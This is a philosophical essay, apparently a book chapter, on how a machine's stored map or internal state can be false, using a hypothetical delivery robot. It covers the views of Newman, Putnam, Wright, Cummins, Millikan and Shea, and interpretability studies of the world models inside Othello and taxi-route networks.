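We can use a small map to measure how much ambiguity the structure leaves and how much a causal link removes. Suppose machine D's memory contains four nodes, numbered 1 to 4, with links between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. The building has a kitchen, a pantry, a hall and an office. Doors join each room to the next in that order, and another door joins the office to the kitchen.

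There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the nodes with the rooms. A pairing fits if linked nodes go with rooms that have a door between them. Node 1 can go with any of the four rooms. Node 2 must then go with one of that room's two neighbours, which fixes the rooms for nodes 3 and 4. So 4 × 2 = 8 pairings fit, and the structure rules out the other 16.

An *anchor* is a causal link between one part of a structure and one particular thing in the world. Node 1 would have an anchor if, for instance, D had created it in response to what its camera picked up in the kitchen.

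| Anchors | Pairings that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Node 1 to the kitchen | 2 |
| Node 1 to the kitchen, node 3 to the hall | 2 |
| Node 1 to the kitchen, node 2 to the pantry | 1 |

With node 1 anchored to the kitchen, the ring can still run either way round, so node 2 may be the pantry or the office. Anchoring node 3 to the hall doesn't help, because the hall is opposite the kitchen whichever way the ring runs. Anchoring a neighbour of node 1 settles the direction and so identifies the remaining nodes. How much an anchor contributes therefore depends on where it is in the structure.

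More structure can replace an anchor. If the map also records that the route 1, 2, 3, 4 goes clockwise, only four of the original eight pairings still fit, and a single anchor then reduces them to one.

An irregular building may need no anchors. For example, a lobby might have three doors. The first leads to a cupboard, the second to a study with a washroom behind it, and the third to a row of three storerooms, one behind another. These seven rooms can be paired with seven nodes in 5,040 ways, but only one pairing matches the doors to the links. The lobby must be the node with three links, since no other room has three doors. The three branches have different lengths, so none of them can be swapped.

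This result assumes that a link on the map stands for a door and that the map is of this building. The second assumption is needed because an identical building across the road would fit the map equally well.

### Newman's objection

We learn little from a structure unless we know what its links stand for, as the mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued a year earlier, in *The Analysis of Matter*, that through perception we know only the physical world's structure. On this view, we know that physical things stand in *some* relation with a certain pattern, but not which relation. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing, because a relation with that pattern always exists if there are enough things.

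To prove this, we can pair any four things, such as teacups, with the nodes of machine D's map in any way. We call two cups R-related if their nodes are linked. The cups then form a ring under R, just as the nodes do under their links. Nobody would think of R without first looking at the map, but it is a set of pairs like any other relation.

The same thing happens in the building. Of the 64 relations that satisfy the two postulates about "joined", three arrange the four rooms in a ring. The hall is opposite the kitchen in one, as it is in the ring formed by the doors, opposite the pantry in another, and opposite the office in the third. Each of these relations fits eight pairings of nodes and rooms, so together they fit all 24. If the links can stand for any relation, the structure therefore excludes no pairing. In the building with seven rooms, allowing any relation raises the number of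 pairings that fit from 1 to 5,040.

This also removes the possibility of error. Suppose a builder bricks up the door between the office and the kitchen. The doors no longer connect the rooms in a ring, so the map should now be false. But the four rooms still form a ring under R, so if the map means only that they form a ring under some relation, it is still true. It would be false only if the building had the wrong number of rooms. Simple detectors had the same problem, because their content could always expand to include whatever had caused the supposed mistake. A map has far more structure than a thermostat's strip, but that doesn't help if its content can expand in the same way.

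Russell accepted the objection in a letter to Newman. He said he had not really meant that we know only structure, and that he had assumed all along that perceptions and physical events could be next to each other in space and time. So he had been relying on a relation he already took to be the same for perceptions and physical events.

### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the late 1970s and early 1980s that no amount of stored information singles out what words or symbols refer to. If he is right, Newman's objection still applies when D stores much more than the links, such as which rooms are dusty, which contain parcels, and what its camera has picked up in each.

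In the seven-room building, his method is to choose a swap and then adjust everything to fit it. For example, the lobby could swap places with the cupboard while the other rooms stay as they are.

- The symbol for the lobby now stands for the cupboard, and the symbol for the cupboard stands for the lobby.
- The symbol for "dusty" now applies to a room if the room it swaps with is dusty. For the five rooms that stay put, this makes no difference.
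- The symbol for "joined" now applies to two rooms if there is a door between the rooms they swap with.

On the new reading, the stored sentence "the lobby is dusty" is about the cupboard, and it is true if the room that swaps with the cupboard, the lobby, is dusty. So it is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. The same holds for every other sentence that D could store. Putnam's own example was "a cat is on a mat". He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" so that in some situations they apply to cherries and trees, yet the whole sentence is true in exactly the same situations as before.

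Putnam's argument is in one way less damaging to the idea of machine error than Newman's. The swap preserves the truth or falsehood of every sentence, so a map that is false on the ordinary reading is also false on the swapped one. But we can't tell from the structure which things the map is wrong about. An engineer couldn't use it to work out whether D has a wrong entry for the lobby or for the cupboard.

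Putnam anticipated the objection that the symbol for the lobby refers to the lobby because the lobby caused it. He answered that a causal theory of reference is only more theory to interpret. If we add the sentence "this symbol refers to the room that caused it", we can reinterpret "refers" and "caused" along with everything else.

This answer seems to confuse a causal link with a description of one. Suppose D's memory contains the line "node 1 was created in the lobby". Putnam's method can reinterpret the symbols in that line. But light from the lobby also reached D's camera and led the software to create node 1, and that event contains no symbols to reinterpret. A causal theory of reference, if it is correct, requires the right causal connection to exist, not just a sentence about it to be true. The philosopher David Lewis made this point in 1984.

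### Restricting the relations

Lewis also defended the other main reply, that only some relations are eligible to be what a symbol stands for. Eligible relations, such as "joined by a door", mark real similarities and differences among things, while others, such as R, are arbitrary collections. If an interpretation has to use eligible relations wherever possible, Newman's teacups no longer fit the map, and the map of the ring is false once the door is bricked up.

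This reply deals with relations invented to fit the map, but it works less well against ordinary relations that compete with doors. Suppose the seven rooms also have heating pipes, which happen to form the same pattern as the doors but with different rooms in each position. A storeroom, for example, might have three pipes leading from it. The map then fits both the doors and the pipes. Both relations are real, and the pipes would matter more to a plumber. Neither the pattern nor the idea of a real similarity makes machine D's map a map of the doors rather than the pipes.

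It is also hard to say which relations are eligible without already considering a machine's purposes. For example, doors are not a category in fundamental physics. They are more than an arbitrary collection of gaps in walls only because people and robots can go through them.

### What anchors can and cannot settle

Anchors apply to the nodes and resemble the causal links that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan proposed for names. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) explains that, on their view, a name refers to whatever has a suitable causal link to it, even if the speaker can't describe that thing. The link starts when somebody first names the thing. Machine D could acquire a node for the kitchen in much the same way on its first visit, without storing anything that distinguishes this kitchen from every other.

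A robot then has to renew the link each time it returns. Roboticists call this ability place recognition, and *Going Places* (Milford and Fischer, 2025) reviews how machines and animals achieve it. Whenever D's software matches a camera picture to its stored record of the kitchen, node 1 gains another connection with the same room. This also ties the map to one building. The identical building across the road has the right pattern of doors, but no light from its lobby ever reached D's camera.

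However, anchors do not settle what the links mean. Suppose all four nodes of the ring are anchored, so that node 1 is the kitchen, node 2 the pantry, node 3 the hall and node 4 the office. The builder then bricks up the door from the office to the kitchen. The map is now false if its links stand for doors, but R still holds between the office and the kitchen, because R holds between any rooms whose nodes are linked. Even when we fix what every node stands for, Newman can still choose the relation, and there is always a contrived one that includes the office and the kitchen.

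The anchors share a weakness with all causal links. The path from the kitchen to node 1 runs through the light from the kitchen and the picture in the camera, and node 1 could stand for any of these. The map's structure doesn't rule out the pictures, because although they have no doors between them, they follow one another in a regular order as D drives around. A picture of the kitchen can lead directly to one of the pantry, but not to one of the hall. Pictures therefore have a ring of their own, in which two kinds of picture are neighbours if one can follow the other. If the nodes stand for these pictures, the entire map is about D's camera, and every node has as good a causal link as before. Sloman presumably had this kind of possibility in mind when he cited the traditional arguments for scepticism, which allow all our experience to be as it is while the world behind it is different.

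### What the machine does with the map

The remaining reply is based on how the machine uses its map. D plans a route by following links, then drives it. If the map links the kitchen to the pantry, D gets its parcel to the pantry when there is a door between them, but not when there is only a wall. Whether the two rooms share a heating pipe or belong to Newman's R makes no difference. D's ability to drive from one room to the other explains why plans based on the map succeed, so it is the best candidate for what the links stand for.

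The way D uses the map also counts against the view that the map is about pictures. D has to bring the parcel to someone waiting in the kitchen, and the delivery would fail if D stood in a cellar while its camera received a perfect picture of the kitchen.

*A Mechanistic Model of Three Facets of Meaning* (Roy, 2007) describes a working robot that connects words to use in this way. The robot translates speech into changes in its control system's memory. The same memory links what its sensors register to how it moves, so a word is connected to an object through what the robot will then do about that object.

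Use can even settle an ambiguity in an ordinary computer's logic circuits that matters to anyone who wants to call a stored sentence false. Sloman pointed out that nothing in the circuits requires 1 to stand for "true" and 0 for "false", as computer manuals usually state. An "and" circuit gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we read 0 as "true" and 1 as "false" instead, the same circuit gives "false" only when both inputs are "false", which makes it an "or" circuit. Swapping the two values and renaming the circuits leaves every calculation unchanged, just as reversing the ring of rooms leaves every door in place.

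Sloman looked for the missing difference in how a machine uses its stored sentences. In the simplest case, the machine by convention stores a sentence only if it is true, so it needs no separate sign for "true". A deeper difference comes from the machine's goals, because true beliefs generally lead to plans that work and false ones generally do not. He noted that this connection is loose, because a true belief can contribute to a disastrous plan if the machine combines it with a false one.

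### Wright's theory

Ian Wright, a former doctoral student of Sloman's, tried to turn the idea of a loop between machine and environment into exact definitions. His chapter *Loop-Closing Semantics* (in *From Animals to Robots and Back*, ed. Wyatt, Petters and Hogg, 2014) begins with a thermometer, which has no such loop. A man from the moon finds one, tries it in ice and in boiling water, and sees the mercury move from 0 to 100. He concludes that "°C" is a unit of length and that the device is for measuring how much mercury expands. He is right about how it works, since the height of the mercury depends on temperature in the same way whether people use it to learn about the temperature or the mercury. Wright holds that a thermometer has only the content its users give it.

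Wright argues that a thermostat is different because it uses its own reading. It compares the reading with a setting and acts until the two match. He proposes the following procedure for finding out what the reading is about.

1. Imagine all the surroundings in which the thermostat's output could affect its own reading.
2. Keep those in which it can reach its setting and stop, and in which its own action brings this about, without help from a passing sunbeam or a second heater. Wright calls these loop-closing models.
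3. For each of them, list the features on the path from the heater back to the sensor.
4. Combine the lists, and remove every feature that the thermostat can do without.

In a closed room, air temperature and air pressure rise together, so the list is "air temperature and air pressure". Inside a balloon that is free to expand, the pressure does not follow the temperature, so the list is just "air temperature". The combined list is "(air temperature and air pressure) or air temperature", which reduces to "air temperature". If a metal wire connects the heater to the sensor, the list is "metal temperature and metal volume". If a ceramic casing then stops the wire from expanding, the list is just "metal temperature". Combining all these lists leaves "air temperature or metal temperature". Someone who knows the theory of heat can describe both as temperature. Wright calls the result the *manipulable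 feature* and holds that the thermostat's reading refers to it.

One attraction of Wright's theory is that an observer can check whether a machine has succeeded without knowing what any of its states mean. The theory defines success as the machine's coming to rest through its own action. This avoids a circle in the view, suggested by many philosophers, that a belief is true if it leads to successful action. If an action succeeds by satisfying a desire, that view assumes we already know what the desire is about.

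Wright's theory does allow for misrepresentation. A machine might sound a siren whenever its software classifies a camera picture as a dog. In dim light, the software also responds to cats and to a cardboard cutout of a dog. Real dogs and cats run away from the siren, which lets the machine come to rest. Its state therefore means "dog, or cat in dim light", so the machine makes no mistake when a cat sets it off in dim light. The cardboard dog stays where it is, so the machine's state is false of the cardboard. This reduces the disjunction problem but doesn't eliminate it, and Wright expects some indeterminacy of this kind.

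On Wright's theory, the magnetosomes in Dretske's bacteria have no content of their own, so there is no need to decide whether they represent magnetic north or oxygen-poor water. A magnetosome turns a bacterium as a compass needle turns, and nothing in the bacterium compares the direction with a goal and acts on the difference.

The control for McCarthy's electric blanket sits beside the bed and registers the temperature of the room, but it heats the bed, and almost none of that heat gets back to the control. Wright concludes that a thermostat's state is false when it measures one room and heats another, with no heat passing between them, because it can't change the temperature it measures. By the same reasoning, the blanket's control would be wrong on every ordinary night, even when the room is as warm as it registers. Papineau's rule gives a better result here, since it doesn't require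 the response to change the room's condition. It also gives a better result for a computer that predicts eclipses, since the computer can't affect the moon.

Wright's theory also has difficulty with small errors. Suppose a thermostat's strip is slightly bent and reads 20 when the room is at 18. The thermostat heats the room to 18 and stops, which closes the loop. On Wright's definition, the reading refers to whatever temperature goes with it, which for this strip is 18, so the reading is true. The theory helps explain why the state is about temperature, but an ordinary inaccurate reading counts as false only if something else, such as the maker's scale, has fixed which temperature each position of the strip should stand for.

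Machine D is more complicated than anything Wright analyses. D can control its own position and the parcel's, but it cannot change the layout of the building. The map has content because D relies on it to control those positions. Wright quotes a remark of Sloman's that suggests how to extend the theory. How precisely a machine's internal states correspond to things outside it depends on how varied its perceptions, goals and actions are. A robot that only ever moved between the kitchen and the pantry would test very little of its map.

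### What stays undecided

With the doors as the relation, and with anchors for the kitchen and the pantry, only one pairing of the four nodes with the four rooms fits. The map could still have more than one content, because node 1 could stand for the whole kitchen or just for its floor. The floors connect wherever the rooms do, D drives on the floors, and every anchor to a room is also an anchor to its floor. Structure, causal links and use therefore can't distinguish these two readings, and a person could construct many more like them.

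Sloman did not expect to eliminate such alternatives. In another 1986 paper, which Wright quotes, he says that an environment that fits a machine's states at one level of description can be extended in many ways at lower levels, as modern physics has extended the world our ancestors knew. Our ancestors' thoughts about fire, for example, did not specify whether it was a substance or a process. His *Reference without Causal Links*, also from 1986, adds that we cannot describe the reality we share with a machine in neutral terms, because any description uses somebody's concepts.

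As with the pigeon on the street lamp, we rarely need to decide whether the map is about rooms or floors to judge whether D is mistaken. If there is a wall where the map has a link, the map is false on both readings.

Other undecided content does affect whether a state is true or false. D's programmers may have labelled the links `door`, while D uses them to decide where it can drive. If an open archway joins two rooms, the link between them is true if it means that D can drive through, but false if it means that there is a door. A door narrower than D reverses these results. We could give use priority over the label, as with the street lamp's `is_night`, but past use can leave the meaning open too. Suppose a doorway is wide enough for D when D carries nothing, but too narrow when it carries a large parcel. If D has never had to distinguish these cases, its past use of the link doesn't determine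 whether the link means that D can get through unloaded or with a large parcel.

Sloman thought that any symbol that gets its meaning from a limited set of axioms or procedures unavoidably has this kind of gap, and that sentences containing it lack definite conditions for being true or false. If he was right, there is no fact about whether the link is false when D gets stuck in the doorway with a large parcel. The programmers can close the gap by making the map record each doorway's width and making D compare it with the width of its load. A recorded width of 90 centimetres for an 80-centimetre doorway would then be plainly wrong.

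## Deciding whether a structured state is false, and of what

A recorded width that is wrong for one doorway may be right for a wider one down the corridor. Likewise, a whole map with a mistake in it may fit some other building exactly. If a map gets its content from its structure, it isn't obvious why it should count as a false map of this building rather than a true map of the other one.

Suppose machine D works in a building with five rooms around a courtyard. The storeroom and the kitchen share a wall with no door in it, but D's map shows a door there. The map also leaves out the door between the office and the storeroom.

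| Pair of rooms | Door in the building | Door on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and pantry | yes | yes |
| Pantry and hall | yes | yes |
| Hall and office | yes | yes |
| Office and storeroom | yes | no |
| Storeroom and kitchen | no | yes |
| The other five pairs | no | no |

The map matches the building on eight of the ten pairs. It matches the building across the road on all ten, because the storeroom there opens off the kitchen instead of the office.

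### Content and target

*Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins 1996) distinguishes a map's content from its target. The map's structure fixes its content, which is the layout the map fits. The machine's use of the map fixes the map's target, which is the layout the machine needs it to fit on a given occasion. An error is a mismatch between the two: "Error lives in the gap between target and content." A mismatch is possible only because each can change without the other.

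His main example is a chess program that looks several moves ahead. To judge a possible series of moves, it must represent the position they would lead to. It builds a table of pieces and squares, but the table shows a different position, which happens to be a stalemate. The program concludes that the moves lead to stalemate and rejects a move it should have considered. The table represents the stalemate accurately, and would be correct if the program were analysing a game that had reached it.

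For Cummins, a representation's target depends on the function of the part of the program that stores it and on the state of the world. If a program is designed to look up a variable called `CURRENT_POSITION` to get the current position, then the target is the current position, whatever the variable contains. D's route planner uses the stored map as a map of the building D is in, so that building is the target, and the map is wrong about two pairs of its rooms.

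D therefore doesn't need to store the sentence "This building has a door between the kitchen and the storeroom." The map gives the layout, and its place in the program makes it a map of this building.

Cummins distinguishes error from falsehood, because a program sometimes needs to represent something that is not the case. If the owner plans to cut a door between the kitchen and the storeroom next month and brick up the other one, he might ask D to work out delivery times for the new layout. The map would be correct for its target, although the layout doesn't exist yet. A state can also be true and still be an error. Cummins imagines a student who has learned a general finding and a narrower version of it, and who gives the narrower one when an exam asks for the general one. Anyone who finds a "false" state in a machine should therefore check whether the machine was using it to describe the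 present situation, to make a plan or to explore a supposition.

### Degrees of accuracy

Cummins's chapter *More about Error* treats accuracy as a matter of degree, while each separate claim is either true or false. If a map shows a door between the storeroom and the kitchen where there is none, the claim that there is a door is false, but the map as a whole can still be fairly accurate.

How accurate D's map is depends on which pairs of rooms we count. It is correct for eight of the ten pairs, but a blank map with no doors would be correct for six. In a row of 100 rooms with 99 doors, a blank map would be correct for 98% of the 4,950 pairs. If we count only the five pairs that have a door in the building or on the map, D's map is correct for three.

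None of these figures gives the number of successful deliveries. Of the ten possible trips between two rooms, the six among the kitchen, pantry, hall and office succeed. The four that start or end in the storeroom fail, because every route on the map for those trips goes through the nonexistent door. A different map might leave out the door between the pantry and the hall and show a nonexistent one between the pantry and the office. It would also agree on eight pairs, but only four trips would succeed.

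Cummins accordingly separates accuracy from *effectiveness*, which is how well a representation serves the system that uses it. A field mouse may do better with a fast visual system that often takes crows for hawks than with a slower and more accurate one. If we defined an accurate representation as an effective one, we could no longer say the mouse gains by giving up accuracy. Similarly, if D only carries parcels between the kitchen and the office, it will never fail, but its map will still be wrong about the storeroom.

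Cummins calls errors that a machine can't avoid, given the kind of representation it has, *forced errors*. D's map can only record a door or no door between two rooms, and neither entry represents a door that opens from one side only. Changing the entry won't help, so a programmer has to give D a richer map. The invented door is an unforced error, since D's map could have represented the kitchen wall correctly.

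### Millikan's objection

The five-room map is a problem for Cummins. It shows the rooms in a chain: storeroom, kitchen, pantry, hall, office. The building's doors also connect the rooms in a chain, but the order is kitchen, pantry, hall, office, storeroom. If we read the map's storeroom as the kitchen, its kitchen as the pantry, and so on along the chain, the map matches the building on all ten pairs of rooms. Fixing the target as *this building* is therefore not enough to make the map wrong.

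Ruth Millikan, who held that a state's content depends on its consumer, made a general version of this point. In her review of Cummins's book, also titled *Representations, targets and attitudes* (Millikan 2000), she points out that the chess program's table could represent any position, given a suitable way of reading it. She holds that the correct reading is the one that design or learning has equipped the consumer to use. Cummins denied that content depends on what the consumer is equipped to use. Millikan objects that, on his view, a representation could be correctly applied even though the system breaks down when using it.

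She seems to be right about the map. The map is wrong because D, on reaching the kitchen, looks up the kitchen node and follows its links. Nothing D does relies on a reading that shifts every room by one. So function settles both which building the map is for and how to read it. Causal links matter too, because D's cameras anchor the kitchen node to the kitchen.

### Shea's exploited correspondences

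Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, builds this dependence on use into the theory. He starts from a definition. Let V be a relation between parts of the machine, H a relation between things in the world, and f a rule that pairs each part with a thing. There is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of parts a and b,

V(a, b) if and only if H(f(a), f(b)).

Such correspondences are everywhere, since Newman's method can always supply a relation to fit. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the mountains and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country. The survey produced a correspondence that somebody could use. To be usable, in his sense, a correspondence must meet two conditions:

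- The machine's processing responds systematically to V.
- H, and the things it relates, matter to the tasks that the machine performs.

The correspondence fixes content only if the machine exploits it, meaning that the correspondence helps explain how the machine succeeds at those tasks.

Shea's main example is place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. While the rat is at rest, they can fire in sequences that match a route it is about to take. Shea supposes, on the current evidence, that the rat picks a short route by picking a short sequence. If so, one cell activating another represents that their places are close together, and this would be false if the places were far apart.

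The conditions exclude relations that nothing uses, such as one among the vervet monkey's alarm calls. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation among the three calls corresponds to height. But no monkey compares one call with another before deciding what to do, so the calls represent nothing about height. Similarly, the order in which D's memory stores the rooms might happen to match their floor areas. The route planner ignores that order, so D does not acquire a false belief if a builder enlarges the pantry and the order no longer matches.

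One problem is that the definition requires a match for every pair. D's map has two mismatches, so under the ordinary reading it has no structural correspondence with the doors and would seem to have no content to be false. A natural reply is that an approximate match can still explain D's successful trips. Six trips succeed because three links match three doors, which is good reason to say that links stand for doors. The fourth link then also stands for a door, although no such door exists. Shea's second condition rules out a contrived relation that counts the kitchen wall as a door, since D can't carry a parcel through the wall.

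### Whether structure makes a difference

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defend structural representation on causal grounds in *Structural representations: causally relevant and different from detectors* (2017). They hold that similarity between a representation and its target is a cause of success if changing the similarity would change how well the system does. We can apply this test to D's map. If we add the missing door between the office and the storeroom and erase the invented one, D's successful trips rise from six to ten. If we only erase the invented door, D still makes six successful trips, but it reports that it has no route to the storeroom instead of driving into the wall.

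They also argue that structural representations differ from detectors such as the street lamp's light sensor. A sceptic can reply that detectors have structure too. The curvature of a thermostat's strip, for instance, rises and falls with the temperature. But the thermostat acts on one reading at a time, while D combines several links in a single plan. Shea discusses a similar case in honeybees. The direction of a bee's dance varies systematically with the direction of the nectar, but these relations hold between dances on different occasions, and a bee that follows one dance doesn't compare it with others.

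Once functions and causes have fixed the target and the reading, structure lets a single reading rule give a definite content to every map D could store. Five rooms have ten pairs, and each pair may or may not have a door, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible maps, including maps of layouts that D has never met and nobody has built. Each of the vervets' three calls needs its own history to mean what it does. The invented door has no such history, since no door there ever caused anything or helped D deliver a parcel, but the map's structure still determines exactly where the entry places the door.

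Collins (2009) makes a similar division in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*. He argues that a state can be true or false only if it refers to something and describes it, and the description can fail to match the thing. He explains the reference by causal history and the description by the state's structure.

But a state's causal history and its present use can point to different targets. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes a machine that makes a mould of a hat and produces a small plastic copy. The copy is a model of that hat because the hat was its template, and it represents the hat's shape but not its colour because the designers built the machine to copy only shape. Suppose a technician surveys the building across the road and loads that map into D by mistake. The map is accurate if its target is the building it was made from, but inaccurate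 if its target is the building D uses it for. The paper describes a similar case in which somebody applies his mental model of a beech to an elm and so has false thoughts about the elm.

Either way, D will drive into the kitchen wall, and its belief about this building is false. But the repair depends on where the map came from. If D drew the map itself and made two mistakes, the technician should correct those two entries. If the map is a good one of another building, he should replace it with a map of this building, because the other entries are right only by chance.

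### A wrong map or a wrong position

D can also hit the kitchen wall because its position marker is wrong. Suppose it has a corrected map and is in the kitchen, but the marker puts it in the office. The map shows a door from the office to the storeroom, so D drives to where that door should be and hits the kitchen wall.

A technician can tell the two faults apart by putting D in the kitchen, setting the marker to "kitchen" and asking for the storeroom again. D will drive into the wall again if the map is wrong, but will set off through the pantry if the map is correct. Researchers who study trained neural networks have to make the same distinction, but they first have to find out whether the network has anything like a map or a marker.

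### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, reports the best-known early experiment of this kind. It used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move from the moves so far. They trained it on 20 million randomly generated games and never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

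They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. As with the classifier that counted legs, this did not show that the network itself used the information. To test whether it did, they changed the internal activity until the probe read one square differently, for example as a white disc instead of a black one, and compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 such edits, the two differed by an average of about 2.7 moves before the edit and about 0.1 after it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

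This is close to the test that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski propose, and it meets Shea's condition that processing should respond to the structure. It also deliberately creates a false state. The target is still the game on the list, but the internal board now shows a different position, and the network makes the mistakes about moves that one would expect from that position.

Li and colleagues had much less success with simpler, linear probes that looked for black and white discs. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well if they look for the current player's discs and the opponent's. The same pattern of activity can therefore stand for a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next. A researcher who read it as always meaning "black" would wrongly attribute errors to the network on every other move. Millikan's point about the reading rule applies here too, although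 nobody wrote the rule down.

### The taxi network

A year later, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues judged a different network much less favourably. They generated routes through Manhattan using real pick-up and drop-off points from New York taxi rides, and trained networks to predict each turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. In 99% of cases, the most accurate network, trained on random walks through the streets, predicted a turn that the street map allowed.

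But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes each network produced, it bore little resemblance to Manhattan. It contained streets that could not exist, some crossing the real ones at impossible angles. The networks also did much worse after forced detours. They concluded that the networks' underlying models of the city were incoherent, which would make this a case of a badly wrong map.

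*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) disputes that conclusion, based on the random-walk network's internal activity. The network has a distinct pattern of activity for each of 4,516 intersections. For 99.6% of them, a simple reading of the activity identified the intersection at least 90% of the time. The patterns also encoded the correct set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections.

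To test for streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a turn as input, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets they tested, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%. They call the map highly faithful, which seems fair for the intersections but less so for the streets, since the correct intersection did not rank first for nearly a quarter of them. Another method, which trained a separate probe for each kind of turn, found the right next intersection in 89.2% of cases.

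They also edited the network's position state, replacing the current intersection with one next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn would have reached the destination from the new position in at least one ride. One success per intersection is a lenient standard, but it shows that the position state helps determine the turn.

The impossible streets come mostly from that position state. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak and noise is high, the pattern for another intersection can interfere. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Anyone who draws a map from its routes will record this turn as a street that doesn't exist. Similarly, somebody who watched D drive at the kitchen wall might conclude that its map had a door there.

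Beckmann and colleagues ran their own version of the test used to reconstruct the map and found an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides. They sorted most of these turns into four groups.

| Type of failure | Share of illegal turns | State of the network's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection is the most active |
| Silent slip | 24% | The right one is the most active, but others affect the turn |
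| Full corruption | 29% | The true signal is very weak, and its strongest rival is unrelated |
| Give-up slip | 16% | Late in the ride, a signal to stop appears and noise is high |

Removing the noise from the position state reduced the probability of an illegal turn substantially in every group, including by 0.80 in fatal slips and 0.90 in silent ones. This is good evidence that the position state caused these failures, but only some of them are well described as a false belief about position. The description fits a fatal slip, where the network represents one intersection and the ride has reached another. In a silent slip, the strongest signal is correct, so there may be no single false state. Full corruption looks more like a loss of information about position than a false belief about it.

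Some false positions do no visible harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so a small error often yields the pattern of an intersection where the chosen turn is still legal. The network can then recover its position from its record of recent ones. A test that checks only for illegal turns would miss these errors.

The detours had a similar effect. Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test that forces the network, three times out of four, to take the legal turn it rated least likely. The network made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides. Single forced turns disturbed its position no more than ordinary ones, but repeated ones left it far from its destination late in a ride, a situation it had almost never met in training. Another of the 2024 tests checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, as it should.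 Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs of routes. The network failed the test on 94 of them, but it represented the shared intersection correctly in all 146.

The reversal is convincing for this network, though the 2024 study also trained others on shorter and more direct routes, and those may have poorer maps. The reversal also limits what we can infer from success, the evidence on which Shea and others rely, because success and failure depend on the map, the position and the means of choosing a direction together. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate state that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. An observer could easily have mistaken this for ignorance of the streets.

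### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planets orbiting a sun, and it learned to predict their positions very accurately. Newton's law explains such orbits by a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further on a small amount of data about forces, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The formulas they found were not Newton's, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

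We can't infer that the network had a false belief about gravity, because it may have represented nothing about forces until the second round of training required it to. In that case it was not wrong about forces, just as a map that leaves out the heating pipes is not wrong about the pipes. The first round rewarded the network for predicting positions, which it could do without any state whose function was to represent a force. Kepler, similarly, described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton published his law of gravitation.

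The same study found a clearer case of error in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network further to report the whole board, it often reported a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. This suggests that the network tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves, much as the taxi network gives similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns. The reported board is false of the game. It is harder to say whether the network's own state was false before it was asked for a board, because that state may have represented only what the two boards have in common.

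## Checking whether the machine can detect its own error

When machine D drives into the kitchen wall, a technician with a plan of the building can see that its map is false. D has only the map, a position marker, a camera and perhaps a bumper, and these may or may not give it any sign that something is wrong. If they cannot, some philosophers would say that the error exists only for the technician, because D's map never represented anything to D. Others think that a state can be false whether or not the machine can find out.

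### What makes "true" different from "false"

To reject a false state, a machine has to treat "false" differently from "true". Sloman noticed in 1985 that this is harder than it looks. He used logic circuits to show that we can swap "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" without changing any of a computer's formal operations.

Storing sentences doesn't remove the symmetry between true and false. A machine can store both true and false sentences, with a mark beside each or in two lists, but the marks or lists alone don't show which sentences are true.

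A machine's reasoning doesn't settle which of its states mean "true" and which mean "false" either. In Prolog, a programming language based on logic, a program answers a question by trying to derive the answer from stored facts, so a completed derivation seems to mean truth and a failed one falsity. Sloman objected that we can also read a proof as a refutation. For example, the step from "A and B" to "A" ordinarily means that if "A and B" is true, then A is true. If we swap "true" with "false" and "and" with "or", the same step means that if "A or B" is false, then A is false. Both inferences are valid, and the machine does the same thing in each case.

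Sloman suggested three things that could distinguish truth from falsity for a machine, one of which is checking. A vision program may drop a conclusion that it drew from a noisy picture, and a program carrying out a plan may test whether the plan's assumptions still hold. Truth is then associated with surviving thorough checks and falsity with being rejected. Sloman called this ability "an elementary form of self-consciousness", but he admitted that the checking may itself contain errors. For example, if D mistakes a shadow for a closed door when it checks its camera image, it will erase a correct entry.

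Another proposal is that storing a sentence counts as asserting it, so the machine needs no separate sign for "true". This alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, because a machine could also store a list of sentences it has rejected. The accepted list is the one the machine relies on when it acts.

Sloman thought the connection with desires went deeper, because true beliefs generally let a machine satisfy its desires by rational planning. Suppose D drives between two rooms when the map's entry for them is 1 and avoids that route when the entry is 0. If 1 meant "no door", D would plan routes through walls, and its deliveries would succeed only where its map was false.

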